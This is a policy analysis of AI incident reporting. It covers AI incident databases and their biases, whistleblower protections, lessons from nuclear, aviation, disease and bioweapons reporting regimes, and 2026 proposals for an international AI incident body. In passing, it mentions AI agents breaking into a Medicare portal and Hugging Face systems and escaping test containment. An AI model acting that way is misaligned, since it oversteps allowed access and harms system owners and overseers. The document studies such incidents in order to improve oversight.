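People report incidents to the AI Incident Database by filling in a web form with the address, date and full text of a published source. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors then search for an existing entry on the same event and, if they find one, add the new source to it. Otherwise they check that the source describes a specific event, that an AI system helped cause it, that the event caused or nearly caused harm, and that the evidence is adequate. They then write a cautious title and a paragraph of about 500 characters, and go through a checklist before publishing.

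The editors record what public sources allege and don't investigate it themselves, which limits who can report incidents to the database. Suppose a bank's scoring program wrongly refuses a loan to a shopkeeper in Lima. If a newspaper has covered her case, she can submit the article. Otherwise, she would first have to make her complaint public, for example by posting about it on social media, and the editors may accept that post as a source.

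*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, up from the roughly 750 reviewed in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). The database had received 5,866 submissions. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, an average of 40 each, and the rest were anonymous. Several submissions often concern the same incident, so these figures don't show how many submissions the editors rejected. Readers can see the queue of submissions under review and a leaderboard of top submitters on the database's site.

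The OECD is still developing a process for open submissions to its AI incident monitor, which relies on software to find events in the news. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, two OpenAI models then sort AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They classify both the event's summary and the individual articles, and if the articles get different labels, the most common one is used. A third OpenAI model writes the entry from three articles. The OECD does not verify the underlying news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

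OpenAI's models therefore also classify news about OpenAI. This doesn't necessarily skew the results, but the OECD could check by running a sample of the news through another company's model.

### Researchers and whistleblowers

Independent researchers can document incidents that nobody has reported, as the four researchers did when they counted the agents' edits on DseWiki. A researcher who finds a security weakness usually tells the developer privately, allows time for a repair (90 days is a common limit in computer security) and then publishes the finding. The developer checks the claim first, and other researchers can check it after publication. Nobody keeps an official count of these reports. Many would not qualify as incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors class a demonstrated weakness as an "issue" unless it has caused harm or nearly caused it.

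Some researchers build their own registers. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) presents one for AI agents that requires each entry to describe the mechanism of the failure. The AI Incident Database makes such details optional, and the OECD's monitor has no explicit field for them.

Whistleblowers matter most when nobody outside the company knows about an incident. In the four weeks before OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion, only someone at the company could have reported it. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report incidents. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees may also report to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities.

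However, the protection covers only staff whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only disclosures about catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act. An engineer worried about an intrusion into a statistics portal might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead. The EU's AI Act extends general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it, and the Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous online channel for these reports.

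In all these cases the recipient checks the report and decides what to do, and the public may never hear of it. Experts at The Future Society's London meeting suggested that legislators void non-disclosure agreements when companies use them to stop staff reporting AI hazards to the authorities. They also wanted companies to create reporting channels outside the management hierarchy, since the manager who receives a warning may be responsible for the problem.

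People who don't work for a developer have fewer options. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers, but only about critical safety incidents. The shopkeeper's refused loan would not count, even if she lived in California.

### What the databases can and cannot measure

An incident reaches a public database only if somebody detects it, recognises that AI was involved, makes a record and reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Mengesha and colleagues describe these six stages as a funnel in which biases multiply. Suppose that one type of incident has a 90% chance of passing each stage and another has a 50% chance:

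0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

If both types happened equally often, the first would appear in the database 34 times as often as the second. These percentages are invented to illustrate how moderate biases at each stage can make the total very misleading.

News coverage is the most obvious source of bias. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, and the articles that people submit to the AI Incident Database are almost all in English, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports that in AIAAIC, another public register with human editors, the United States accounted for 46.9% of incidents, the United Kingdom for 6.5% and China for 5.9%. These shares cannot show whether AI is more dangerous in the United States than in China, because they also reflect where journalists write about AI and which languages the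 editors read.

Harm that builds up slowly is also hard to find in the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that the databases probably undercount dependence on chatbots and subtle persuasion, which rarely produce a single reportable event. The study's accounts all came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none came from children.

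The number of articles attached to an incident also depends on who submits them. One prolific submitter told researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much attention an incident received.

Duplicates can distort trends. The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for four days, so later coverage may appear as a separate incident. Mengesha and colleagues show how much this matters by examining American chatbot users who seek support over suicide or self-harm. They searched both databases for cases in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated the number of such conversations from company data and surveys.

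| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of all conversations seeking such support | 60% | 33% |

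The estimates suggest that harmful conversations increased by about two-thirds because many more people were using chatbots, even though chatbots became safer per conversation. The monitor's entries alone would suggest an almost tenfold increase. But the estimates apply OpenAI's figures to every other chatbot, and the researchers' own model gave only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell. The comparison is better evidence that raw counts can mislead than that chatbots are getting safer.

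Incidents that stay inside companies are missing from public databases. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged three of these databases into 9,001 incidents and compared them with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. They could match 1,901 incidents to filings from before and after the event, and companies had reported 33 of these (1.7%) in those filings. Securities filings exist to inform investors, and companies may have disclosed the other incidents elsewhere, so the low share doesn't show that they concealed them. The study began with incidents that were already public, so it can't show how many remain secret.

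McGregor founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to contribute their own records, but after eight years they mostly haven't. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he attributes this to liability. A candid internal account of what went wrong helps engineers, but a court can order the company to give it to someone suing it. He recommends that governments begin by collecting AI security incidents, since they already have working arrangements for sharing information about software vulnerabilities.

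Public databases are still useful for finding examples of a particular failure and, once duplicates are removed, for setting a minimum number of known cases. They can also track media attention, as the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* does by sorting coverage into 14 themes. But attention can change without any change in risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that reports increase when the public is interested in AI, while familiar failures may stop making the news. Database entries also rarely contain enough technical detail to establish causes, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), so investigators would need the company's records as well.

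### Harms along the supply chain

Some civil society groups want a record that doesn't depend on news coverage. After the Geneva Dialogue, *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) called for a permanent international mechanism to document AI-related harms. It also called for attention to the whole supply chain, from mining to data processing. One of its examples is a data centre in a region already short of water, where the people affected may never use the AI systems the centre runs.

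Venturini and Meira do not think this necessarily requires a new institution. Unions, journalists and community groups already document such harms, but often lack money and have no formal way to put their evidence before international bodies. Venturini and Meira propose stable funding, shared documentation standards and formal channels into UN processes, including the existing human-rights bodies.

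The current databases could not simply add these cases. The AI Incident Database requires an AI system to have helped cause the harm, which would exclude a miner injured while digging up metal for computer chips. The OECD's broader definition might include the data centre. A supply-chain record would need its own inclusion rules and probably a separate total, because a figure that combined mining injuries with break-ins by AI agents would be of little use for understanding either.

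### The right to complain under the Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 environmental treaty, shows how outsiders can have a formal right to be heard. It gives people the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge those decisions in court. Article 15 required the parties to arrange reviews of compliance with "appropriate public involvement". In 2002 they set up a Compliance Committee, whose members serve in a personal capacity. Since October 2003, members of the public have been able to send it complaints, which the treaty calls "communications".

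A complaint goes through these steps:

1. The committee checks whether it is admissible. It rejects complaints that are anonymous, abusive, manifestly unreasonable or outside the treaty, and considers whether the person could have used a remedy at home.
2. It sends the complaint to the government concerned, which has up to five months to reply in writing.
3. It considers the evidence from both sides, usually at a hearing, and sends them draft findings for comment.
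4. It publishes its findings. The Meeting of the Parties, where all the treaty's members sit, decides whether to endorse them and what to do about a country that has broken the rules.

Governments can veto outsiders in the UN's Global Mechanism but not under the Aarhus Convention, although a new party to the convention could opt out of public complaints for up to four years. The Aarhus committee needs to know who is complaining, but it can keep that person's identity confidential, including from the government, if they fear punishment. A similar rule could protect a whistleblower at an AI company.

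The procedure is slow and has little force against a determined government. In 2008 the environmental law group ClientEarth complained about limited access to the EU's courts. The committee found against the EU, which resisted endorsing the findings in 2017. The treaty's parties endorsed them only in 2021, after the EU had changed its law. That year they also decided to suspend some of Belarus's treaty rights because it had shut down an environmental group, and Belarus withdrew in 2022.

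An AI version of the Aarhus committee would need a treaty that places duties on governments, because the committee reviews states, not companies. Suppose a treaty required every government to run a public reporting channel and answer reports within 60 days. If the shopkeeper in Lima reported the scoring program and heard nothing, she could complain to the committee that Peru had not answered. The committee could not make the bank hand over its records, and it would be too slow for an emergency. But it could find that a country's reporting channel did not work in practice, which the government might not admit.

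### False reports, political use and security flaws

Open reporting invites false claims. A competitor could invent an incident, or a user could blame an AI system for their own mistake. An intake office can discard many false reports quickly if it asks for evidence and sorts reports before investigating. Software can do some of the sorting, as the OECD's monitor does when it reduces about 1,000 AI-related events a day to 10 to 30 entries. But the software filters only for relevance, so a person still has to check whether serious claims are true, as the World Health Organization does with unofficial reports of outbreaks.

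Checking before publication won't catch every error. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise, reclassify or remove an entry if later evidence undermines it, for example by showing that a forensic report was forged. A visible correction would be better than silent removal, because researchers may already have copied the entry.

Governments may also worry that rivals or campaigners will use reports against them. This is likely, but a politically motivated report can still be true. The Aarhus procedure judges the complaint on its merits and lets the government respond. An AI body could likewise let the company or government named in a report respond, with a much shorter deadline than Aarhus's five months. It should publish the report even if it gets no response, because otherwise those named could block publication by not replying.

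Security flaws are the strongest reason for temporary secrecy. The AI Incident Database reveals few new ones because it relies on published material. A body that accepted unpublished reports would hold information that attackers could use, so it would need to tell the affected organisation first and publish later. Services Australia took its Medicare portal offline five days after OpenAI's email, so a delay of a few weeks would have been enough to protect it. Other repairs take longer, but the body should set a final date for publication so that a company can't keep a report secret by never finishing the repair.

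## Which design features made older incident-reporting systems work or fail?

Governments have warned each other about nuclear accidents, air crashes and disease outbreaks for decades, and they exchange yearly declarations about biological research. Reporting has worked best where outsiders could discover an event on their own and where the people who reported it didn't expect punishment. No international body can fine a government for staying silent under any of the four systems. None of the systems covers AI incidents, so any lessons for AI have to be drawn by comparison.

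### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a treaty that obliges them to warn each other.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country concerned must "forthwith" tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and any country that may be affected. It first gives the time, place and nature of the accident, then any details it has of the cause, the weather and the expected spread. The IAEA passes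 the warning on, and every party must keep a contact point available at all times.

The treaty took effect quickly because it needed only three countries to join. According to the United Nations Treaty Series (1986), Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave their definitive signatures on the day of adoption, so it entered into force about a month later without needing the nuclear powers to join first.

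But "forthwith" sets no deadline in hours, and the country that had the accident decides whether it matters to other countries. The list of covered facilities leaves out nuclear weapons, so reporting accidents with them is optional. A country that objects to another's failure to report can eventually go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless the other country opted out of both when it joined.

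These gaps mattered in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, and no country reported a release. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, Mayak, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The amounts that reached most of Europe were too small to endanger health, so a government could have argued that the treaty required no warning. Although monitoring proved that there had been a release, the monitors had no power to make anyone explain it.

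The IAEA also has a public severity scale, from level 1 (an anomaly) to level 7 (a major accident). Each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Japan rated the Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011 at level 4 the next day, level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April, an increase of about a thousandfold in rated severity. The scale helps officials explain an accident to the public, but a rating that can change this much in a month is a poor trigger for an urgent warning. Later that year the IAEA merged its separate websites for emergency messages and event ratings.

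Less dramatic failures at nuclear power plants go to the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. A national coordinator submits an analysis of an event, which regulators and operators in other participating countries can read but the public can't. Confidentiality lets engineers describe mistakes frankly, but stops outsiders from checking how many events go unreported. Claims that the system works well therefore rest mostly on the judgement of the people who use it.

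### Aircraft accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, has a much more precise threshold. The current edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), published by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, defines an accident as an event in which someone is killed or seriously injured, the aircraft sustains damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. An injury is serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital. Dents from a bird strike don't count as damage. A "serious incident" is an event with a high probability of an accident, and the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". Countries must investigate serious incidents too, at least for aircraft above 2,250 kg. In the OECD's terms, these near misses would be hazards.

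Suppose an airliner designed and built in France, registered in Ireland and flown by an Indonesian airline crashes in Malaysia. Malaysia must notify France, Ireland, Indonesia and ICAO "with a minimum of delay". Each of the three countries may send a representative, who gets full access to the evidence. If Malaysia doesn't know about a serious incident on its territory, the country of registration or the airline's country must tell it.

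That rule fits the Medicare case, in which Services Australia did not know that an agent had been in its portal. Another rule addresses the reason OpenAI gave for waiting. Officials may not use incomplete information as a reason to delay a first notification, and they send the missing details later.

ICAO's Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an air accident investigation. Each country needs an investigating authority that is independent of its aviation regulator, and the authority must keep its investigation separate from any proceedings over blame or liability. Cockpit recordings, witness statements and draft reports stay out of those proceedings unless a designated authority, which may be a court, decides that the benefit of disclosing them outweighs the harm to future investigations. ICAO's reason for this restriction is that people will stop talking openly if they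 expect investigators to hand over what they say. Prosecutors can still build a case against a pilot from other evidence.

The rules also require a government to respond to a safety recommendation within 90 days, by describing what it has done or plans to do or by explaining why it won't act.

An airliner crash is hard to hide, so the system's main weakness is in the investigation reports that follow. Investigators should publish a final report within 12 months if possible, and otherwise an interim statement on each anniversary. IATA (2023), the airlines' trade association, found that 96 of 214 investigations from 2018 to 2022 (45%) conformed with the requirements. Only 31 of the 214 produced a report within a year of the accident, and another 58 took between one and three years.

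Later figures are higher than the 45%, but the rise isn't good evidence of improvement. The later figures count completed reports, whereas the 45% refers to investigations that met the requirements, and investigators had also had longer to finish. IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA's *Driving Safety*, a paper from airlines, manufacturers and pilots, reports that 57% of 269 accidents from 2018 to 2023 had led to a final report. IFALPA's *Infographic* gives 63% of 203 accidents from 2019 to 2023. The regional gap is easier to interpret because it comes from a single comparison. BusinessDay's *Most African countries delay, withhold air accident reports* gives a completion rate of 19% in Africa, against the same global average of 63%.

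The three associations blame shortages of money, skills and independence, relying partly on ICAO's safety audits. Some investigators answer to the transport ministry or the aviation regulator, whose own decisions may have contributed to the crash. Searle (2026), in *The Safety Paradox*, adds that the fall in accidents has made the problem worse. The accident rate fell from one in about 269,000 flights in 2005 to one in 760,000 in 2025, and some governments seem to have lost the capacity to investigate. These explanations, unlike the data on completion rates, are mostly the industry's judgement.

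Annex 13 partly addresses the problem of governments that don't respond. If the country where a crash happened doesn't investigate, the country where the aircraft was registered may ask to take over, then the countries of the airline, designer and manufacturer. A country that asks and gets no answer within 30 days should go ahead with whatever information it has. A similar rule lets other participants release a statement on safety issues when the final report is badly overdue. Under both rules, silence counts as consent, so a government can't block the others just by not replying. But both rules are recommendations, and the country that takes over gets no right to enter the crash site or examine the wreckage.

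The system for investigating air crashes is weakest when the investigating government caused the crash. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied it for three days, then admitted it, and still led the investigation because the crash happened on its territory.

ICAO can revise its rules without unanimous consent. Its Council adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote, and the amendment takes effect unless a majority of member countries disapprove. The annex has had 19 amendments since 1951. The changes include protection for records, voluntary reporting and, from 26 November 2026, rules for certain remotely piloted aircraft. A country that can't follow a rule may declare that its own practice differs.

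### Disease outbreaks

The first patients with SARS, a severe respiratory disease, fell ill in China's Guangdong province in November 2002. China confirmed the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2003, after WHO had heard about it from other sources. Governments then rewrote the International Health Regulations, which now bind 197 parties.

The old approach relied on a short list of diseases, which was no help with a new one. The 2005 version keeps a list for the clearest cases. In *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza or SARS always requires notification. For other events, officials answer four questions and must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes. On 31 December 2019, the health commission in Wuhan announced 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown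 cause. The announcement alone was enough to answer them:

| Question | Answer on 31 December 2019 |
|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Yes. Seven of the 27 patients were severely ill. |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Yes. Nobody knew the cause. |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Unclear. Officials had found no obvious spread between people, but Wuhan has an international airport. |
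| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Unclear, though SARS had led to some. |

Two clear answers were enough, so an official who sincerely believed the disease didn't spread between people still had to notify WHO. The main strength of the questions is that officials can use them before anyone knows the cause, and doubt about one question doesn't remove the duty to report.

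In 2009, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested whether officials answer these questions consistently. They invited the contact offices of 193 countries to assess ten invented events, and about three-quarters responded. The offices usually recognised the events that an expert panel considered notifiable, but they disagreed much more about the others. For an early-warning system, this is better than missing notifiable events, since WHO can discard an unnecessary notice. The study can't show how officials behave when a real notice might damage their country's tourism.

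A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent report at national level and another 24 hours to notify WHO, so WHO may not be notified until three days after the report reaches the capital. This doesn't include the time a local clinic takes to notice the outbreak. Governments can also delay the start of the notification period. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations (2005) UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, officials notify WHO of a listed disease within 24 hours of confirming it, after sign-off from the health ministry. If laboratory confirmation takes four days, the notification is delayed by that long, although officials may discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO earlier.

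WHO may act on news stories, reports from doctors and other unofficial sources without waiting for a government to notify it. It can then ask the country to verify the information, and the country has 24 hours to reply. In the Wuhan case, WHO's staff found the commission's announcement online and, on 1 January 2020, asked China to verify it. Chinese officials supplied details on 3 January, after the time limit had passed. Even so, WHO might have learned of the outbreak much later if it had relied on notifications from governments.

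Searching for unofficial reports takes a lot of work. In an average month, according to WHO (2023), staff detected 1,000 relevant signals, singled out 40 and identified 35 new events, which is about 29 signals for every event. An email inbox for official notices would need far fewer staff, but it would have missed the outbreak in Wuhan.

#### Why governments hesitate

Governments that report quickly sometimes suffer for it. South Africa told the world about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in late November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Such bans could discourage other health ministries from reporting quickly.

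Confidentiality reduces this risk a little. WHO normally doesn't make a notification generally available to other governments until it has declared an international emergency or another exception applies. This gives the reporting country time to investigate before anyone closes a border, but it may leave neighbouring countries too little time to respond.

In talks after the pandemic, five governments, including India, Russia and the United States, proposed adding the 48-hour limit for assessment to the main article on notification (proposals compiled in WHO (2023)). The adopted article doesn't include the limit, but this has little legal effect because the limit is already in an annex that is part of the regulations.

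The new text, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), also says countries "should" consult WHO about events they can't yet assess, rather than the earlier "may". If a country turns down WHO's offer to help assess a dangerous event, WHO now "should" share what it knows with other governments, which was previously optional. "Should" is still weaker than "must", and WHO has to take the country's views into account.

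The amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in September 2025, but 11 countries had rejected them, including Brazil, Germany and the United States. Seven of the 11 did so because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. A new committee of governments will discuss how well countries follow the regulations but cannot punish them. The reforms after SARS changed much more than those after Covid-19, even though Covid-19 killed thousands of times as many people.

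### Biological weapons declarations

Since 1987, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to submit a declaration every year, whether or not an incident has occurred. The declarations cover such things as high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories, and are meant to show that a country's research is peaceful. The promise is political and not part of the treaty.

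For most of that time, fewer than half of the parties declared anything in a given year, and the share reached about half only in the early 2020s. The UN made it easier to take part in 2018 by opening an electronic platform. Governments have discussed participation repeatedly, but the forms have not changed since 2011, as an official told the working group in 2025 (transcript by the United Nations).

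Shearer, Potter and colleagues interviewed 53 people for *BWC confidence-building measures*. The paper describes low participation, doubts about whether declarations are complete and accurate, little analysis, and restricted access. The finding on participation is based on a count, but much of the rest is expert opinion, and the interviews can't show which obstacle matters most.

The lack of analysis seems especially damaging. A small UN support unit collects and circulates the forms but has no mandate to check them. UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024), the UN's page of declarations, makes a country's form public only if that country agrees. An official who spends weeks collecting information from laboratories may therefore never hear that anyone used it. The same official can skip a year's form with almost no consequences, and a country with no relevant laboratories has even less reason to submit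 one.

The convention's working group could recommend changes, but it closed its August 2026 session with a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

### The four systems compared

| | Nuclear accidents | Aircraft accidents | Disease outbreaks | Biological declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A release that may matter to another country | Death, serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft; also serious near misses | A listed disease, or two yeses to four questions | None; every party reports every year |
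| Confidentiality | If the sender asks for it | Recordings and statements protected; final report public | WHO normally holds notices back until it declares an emergency | Public only if the country agrees |
| Protection from blame | None | Investigation kept apart from proceedings over blame | None | None |
| Other sources | Any country's radiation monitors | Wreckage, flight recorders, radar | News and other unofficial reports | None within the procedure |
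| Technical secretariat | IAEA relays warnings and information | ICAO receives notices and stores reports | WHO searches, assesses and asks for verification | Small unit collects forms |
| If a government is silent | Dispute procedure, with an opt-out | After 30 days others may investigate | WHO may tell other governments | Other parties can see that it did not declare |

### Which features raise reporting?

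A simple calculation shows how these features work together. Let C be what a government or company loses by reporting an incident, such as trade or customers. Let D be the extra damage it suffers if others find out that it kept quiet, and p the chance that they do. Reporting costs C, while silence costs p × (C + D) on average. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

p > C / (C + D)

If reporting an incident does a government 10 units of harm and being found out adds another 30, staying silent is the better choice unless the chance of discovery is above 25%. Halving the harm from reporting lowers that threshold to about 14%, and so does doubling the extra harm to 60. International bodies can rarely penalize a government, so they mostly have to make reporting less harmful and discovery more likely. These numbers are invented, and officials don't make decisions this neatly, but the formula helps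 explain why the biological declarations do so badly, since a skipped declaration is easy to discover but hardly anyone minds.

The evidence that independent detection matters comes from a few well-documented cases. Sweden's monitors detected radiation before the Soviet Union announced the accident, and online reports of an outbreak appeared before China replied to WHO. These cases can't show how often governments report only because they expect to be found out, since governments that report promptly don't say what they would have done otherwise.

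Protection from blame may encourage people to report incidents. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 incident reports a year. In 2001 a new law made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected controllers who reported promptly from punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. They filed more than 900 reports in the first year. Because the law made all these changes at once, it is unclear how much of the increase came from the protection. The law also applied to individual employees, who fear for their jobs and licences. A government that fears a travel ban, or a company that fears a lawsuit, might respond much less to similar protection.

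The test with invented outbreaks provides the best data on reporting thresholds. It suggests that short questions can produce fairly consistent decisions about serious events, even when the cause is unknown. Nobody has run a comparable test of the nuclear treaty's phrase "radiological safety significance", which gives a reluctant government far more room to avoid reporting.

The case for a technical secretariat rests more on judgement. WHO's monthly figures show how much its staff process, but not how many outbreaks it would have missed without those staff. Comparing WHO with the small unit that handles the biological declarations is also unfair, because governments have a stronger interest in an epidemic in a neighbouring country than in a declaration about vaccine factories. Still, somebody has to read the reports, and the aviation figures show that countries with few investigators publish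 fewer findings even when the rules are clear.

### Where AI differs

Private companies run airlines and many nuclear power plants too, but governments license an airline or a reactor before it operates, and inspectors already know its staff and records. An AI developer can run an experimental model for months without any regulator knowing that it exists.

Outsiders have a harder time finding the source of an AI incident than that of a nuclear accident or an outbreak. A Geiger counter in Sweden can detect a Soviet accident, and a laboratory in Singapore can identify a virus that came from somewhere else. Hugging Face detected an intrusion but could not tell whose models were behind it. The developer's logs serve the same purpose as a flight recorder, but the developer keeps them, whereas an air accident investigator has a right to unhampered access to the recorder. In the Medicare case, nobody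 outside OpenAI had noticed anything, so p was close to zero. OpenAI still reported it, though late, which shows that the formula leaves out some motives.

The causes of AI incidents are also less clear. Engineers can usually establish which part of an aircraft broke, but they may be unable to say why a model ignored a refusal on one occasion and not on another. The behaviour can depend on the model's training, its instructions and other agents it meets. The outbreak questions suit this situation better than Annex 13's investigations because officials can answer them without explaining the model's behaviour. The developer might also replace the model several times during a 12-month investigation.

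Rivalry over capabilities may be the most serious difference. Aircraft manufacturers compete, but a report on a faulty rudder doesn't give a rival government a military advantage. A frank report about an AI agent might reveal how well the agent breaks into networks and how its developer trained it. In this respect AI is closest to the biological declarations, in which governments are asked to describe sensitive research to their rivals. Those declarations have had the poorest participation of the four. This rivalry is another reason to limit a first notice to effects, as in the invented warning about Chengdu.

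## How would the main proposals for an AI incident body perform?

None of the main proposals from autumn 2026 would reliably get a warning to the victim of an AI incident, because none names an office that must send one. All of them call for governments or companies to share more about serious incidents. They differ on who would belong to the body, and most have no rule for how it would make decisions.

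### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. They want an international body to keep a registry of incidents and set containment standards, which are rules for keeping a model under test away from other people's systems. They also want developers to first test the most advanced models on machines disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Six American companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September, but the scientists don't think voluntary commitments are enough.

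Accounts of the registry differ on what it would include. CNA mentions "significant security incidents", whereas BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* mentions every security incident that involves a containment failure. If an agent left its sandbox and the developer caught it ten minutes later, BetaKit's version would include the event, but CNA's might not. The Hugging Face break-in fits both descriptions. The Medicare intrusion is less clear. OpenAI had apparently let that agent look things up online, so a lawyer could argue that it was never contained.

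The scientists want incidents made public eventually but set no deadline, so publication could take a month or ten years. Neither account covers which countries would belong, how they would vote or what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident. The focus on cyberattacks also leaves out most of the harms in the public databases, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm.

BetaKit compares the letter with an idea from Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, for an international "technology stability board". It would regulate the testing, evaluation and release of models as well as handle incident reports. Governments would find such a board much harder to accept than a registry.

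### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint appeal on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. By November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

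The signatories ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include independent evaluation and mandatory tests before release. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of "serious safety incidents". They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

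Under this plan, governments would share incident reports, and the new institution would have no stated role in the sharing. The institution would convene states when a model became capable of something dangerous, whether or not the model had done it. Governments could therefore start sharing reports before the institution exists. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a similar approach after a video meeting of leaders in October. Interested countries would run a pilot to test secure ways of sharing information about serious failures and near misses, then build a wider framework later, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*.

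Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders' call creates no agency, sets no technical thresholds and establishes no mandatory testing. The call also doesn't define a serious safety incident or specify who should receive a report.

The two founders also favor different forums. Stubb would prefer something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, inside the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved. Støre would be glad if the G7 and the G20, a group of large economies, took up the idea, because they are more focused. Both spoke to Politico, as DCNews reported in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

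### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not include the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI. Two weeks later the French president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

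The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning, and call rapid alert systems essential. These systems would cover serious cyber incidents, cases where developers lose control of a model, and other "precursor signals of serious harm", so hazards would count too. Information could pass between companies and governments, among governments, or among companies.

The wording is weaker on specifics, where the signatories only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". They have not yet decided whether to set one up or whether companies would have a vote in it.

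Some of the declaration's other promises are firmer. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels, and developers commit to being able to shut models down during training and internal use, which is when the Medicare intrusion happened. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. This requirement would put real pressure on developers, but the declaration doesn't include it.

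### The Secretary-General's framework

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent oversight, as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the end of that day he asked them to "begin discussions" on it, according to dpa-AFX, which they could do without finishing the framework in 2027.

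All UN members could take part. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, explained the idea in Goldberg's interview *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Gill ruled out uniform global regulation. Countries would make their own choices but share some features, such as common terminology, comparable evaluations of models and transparency about serious incidents and near misses.

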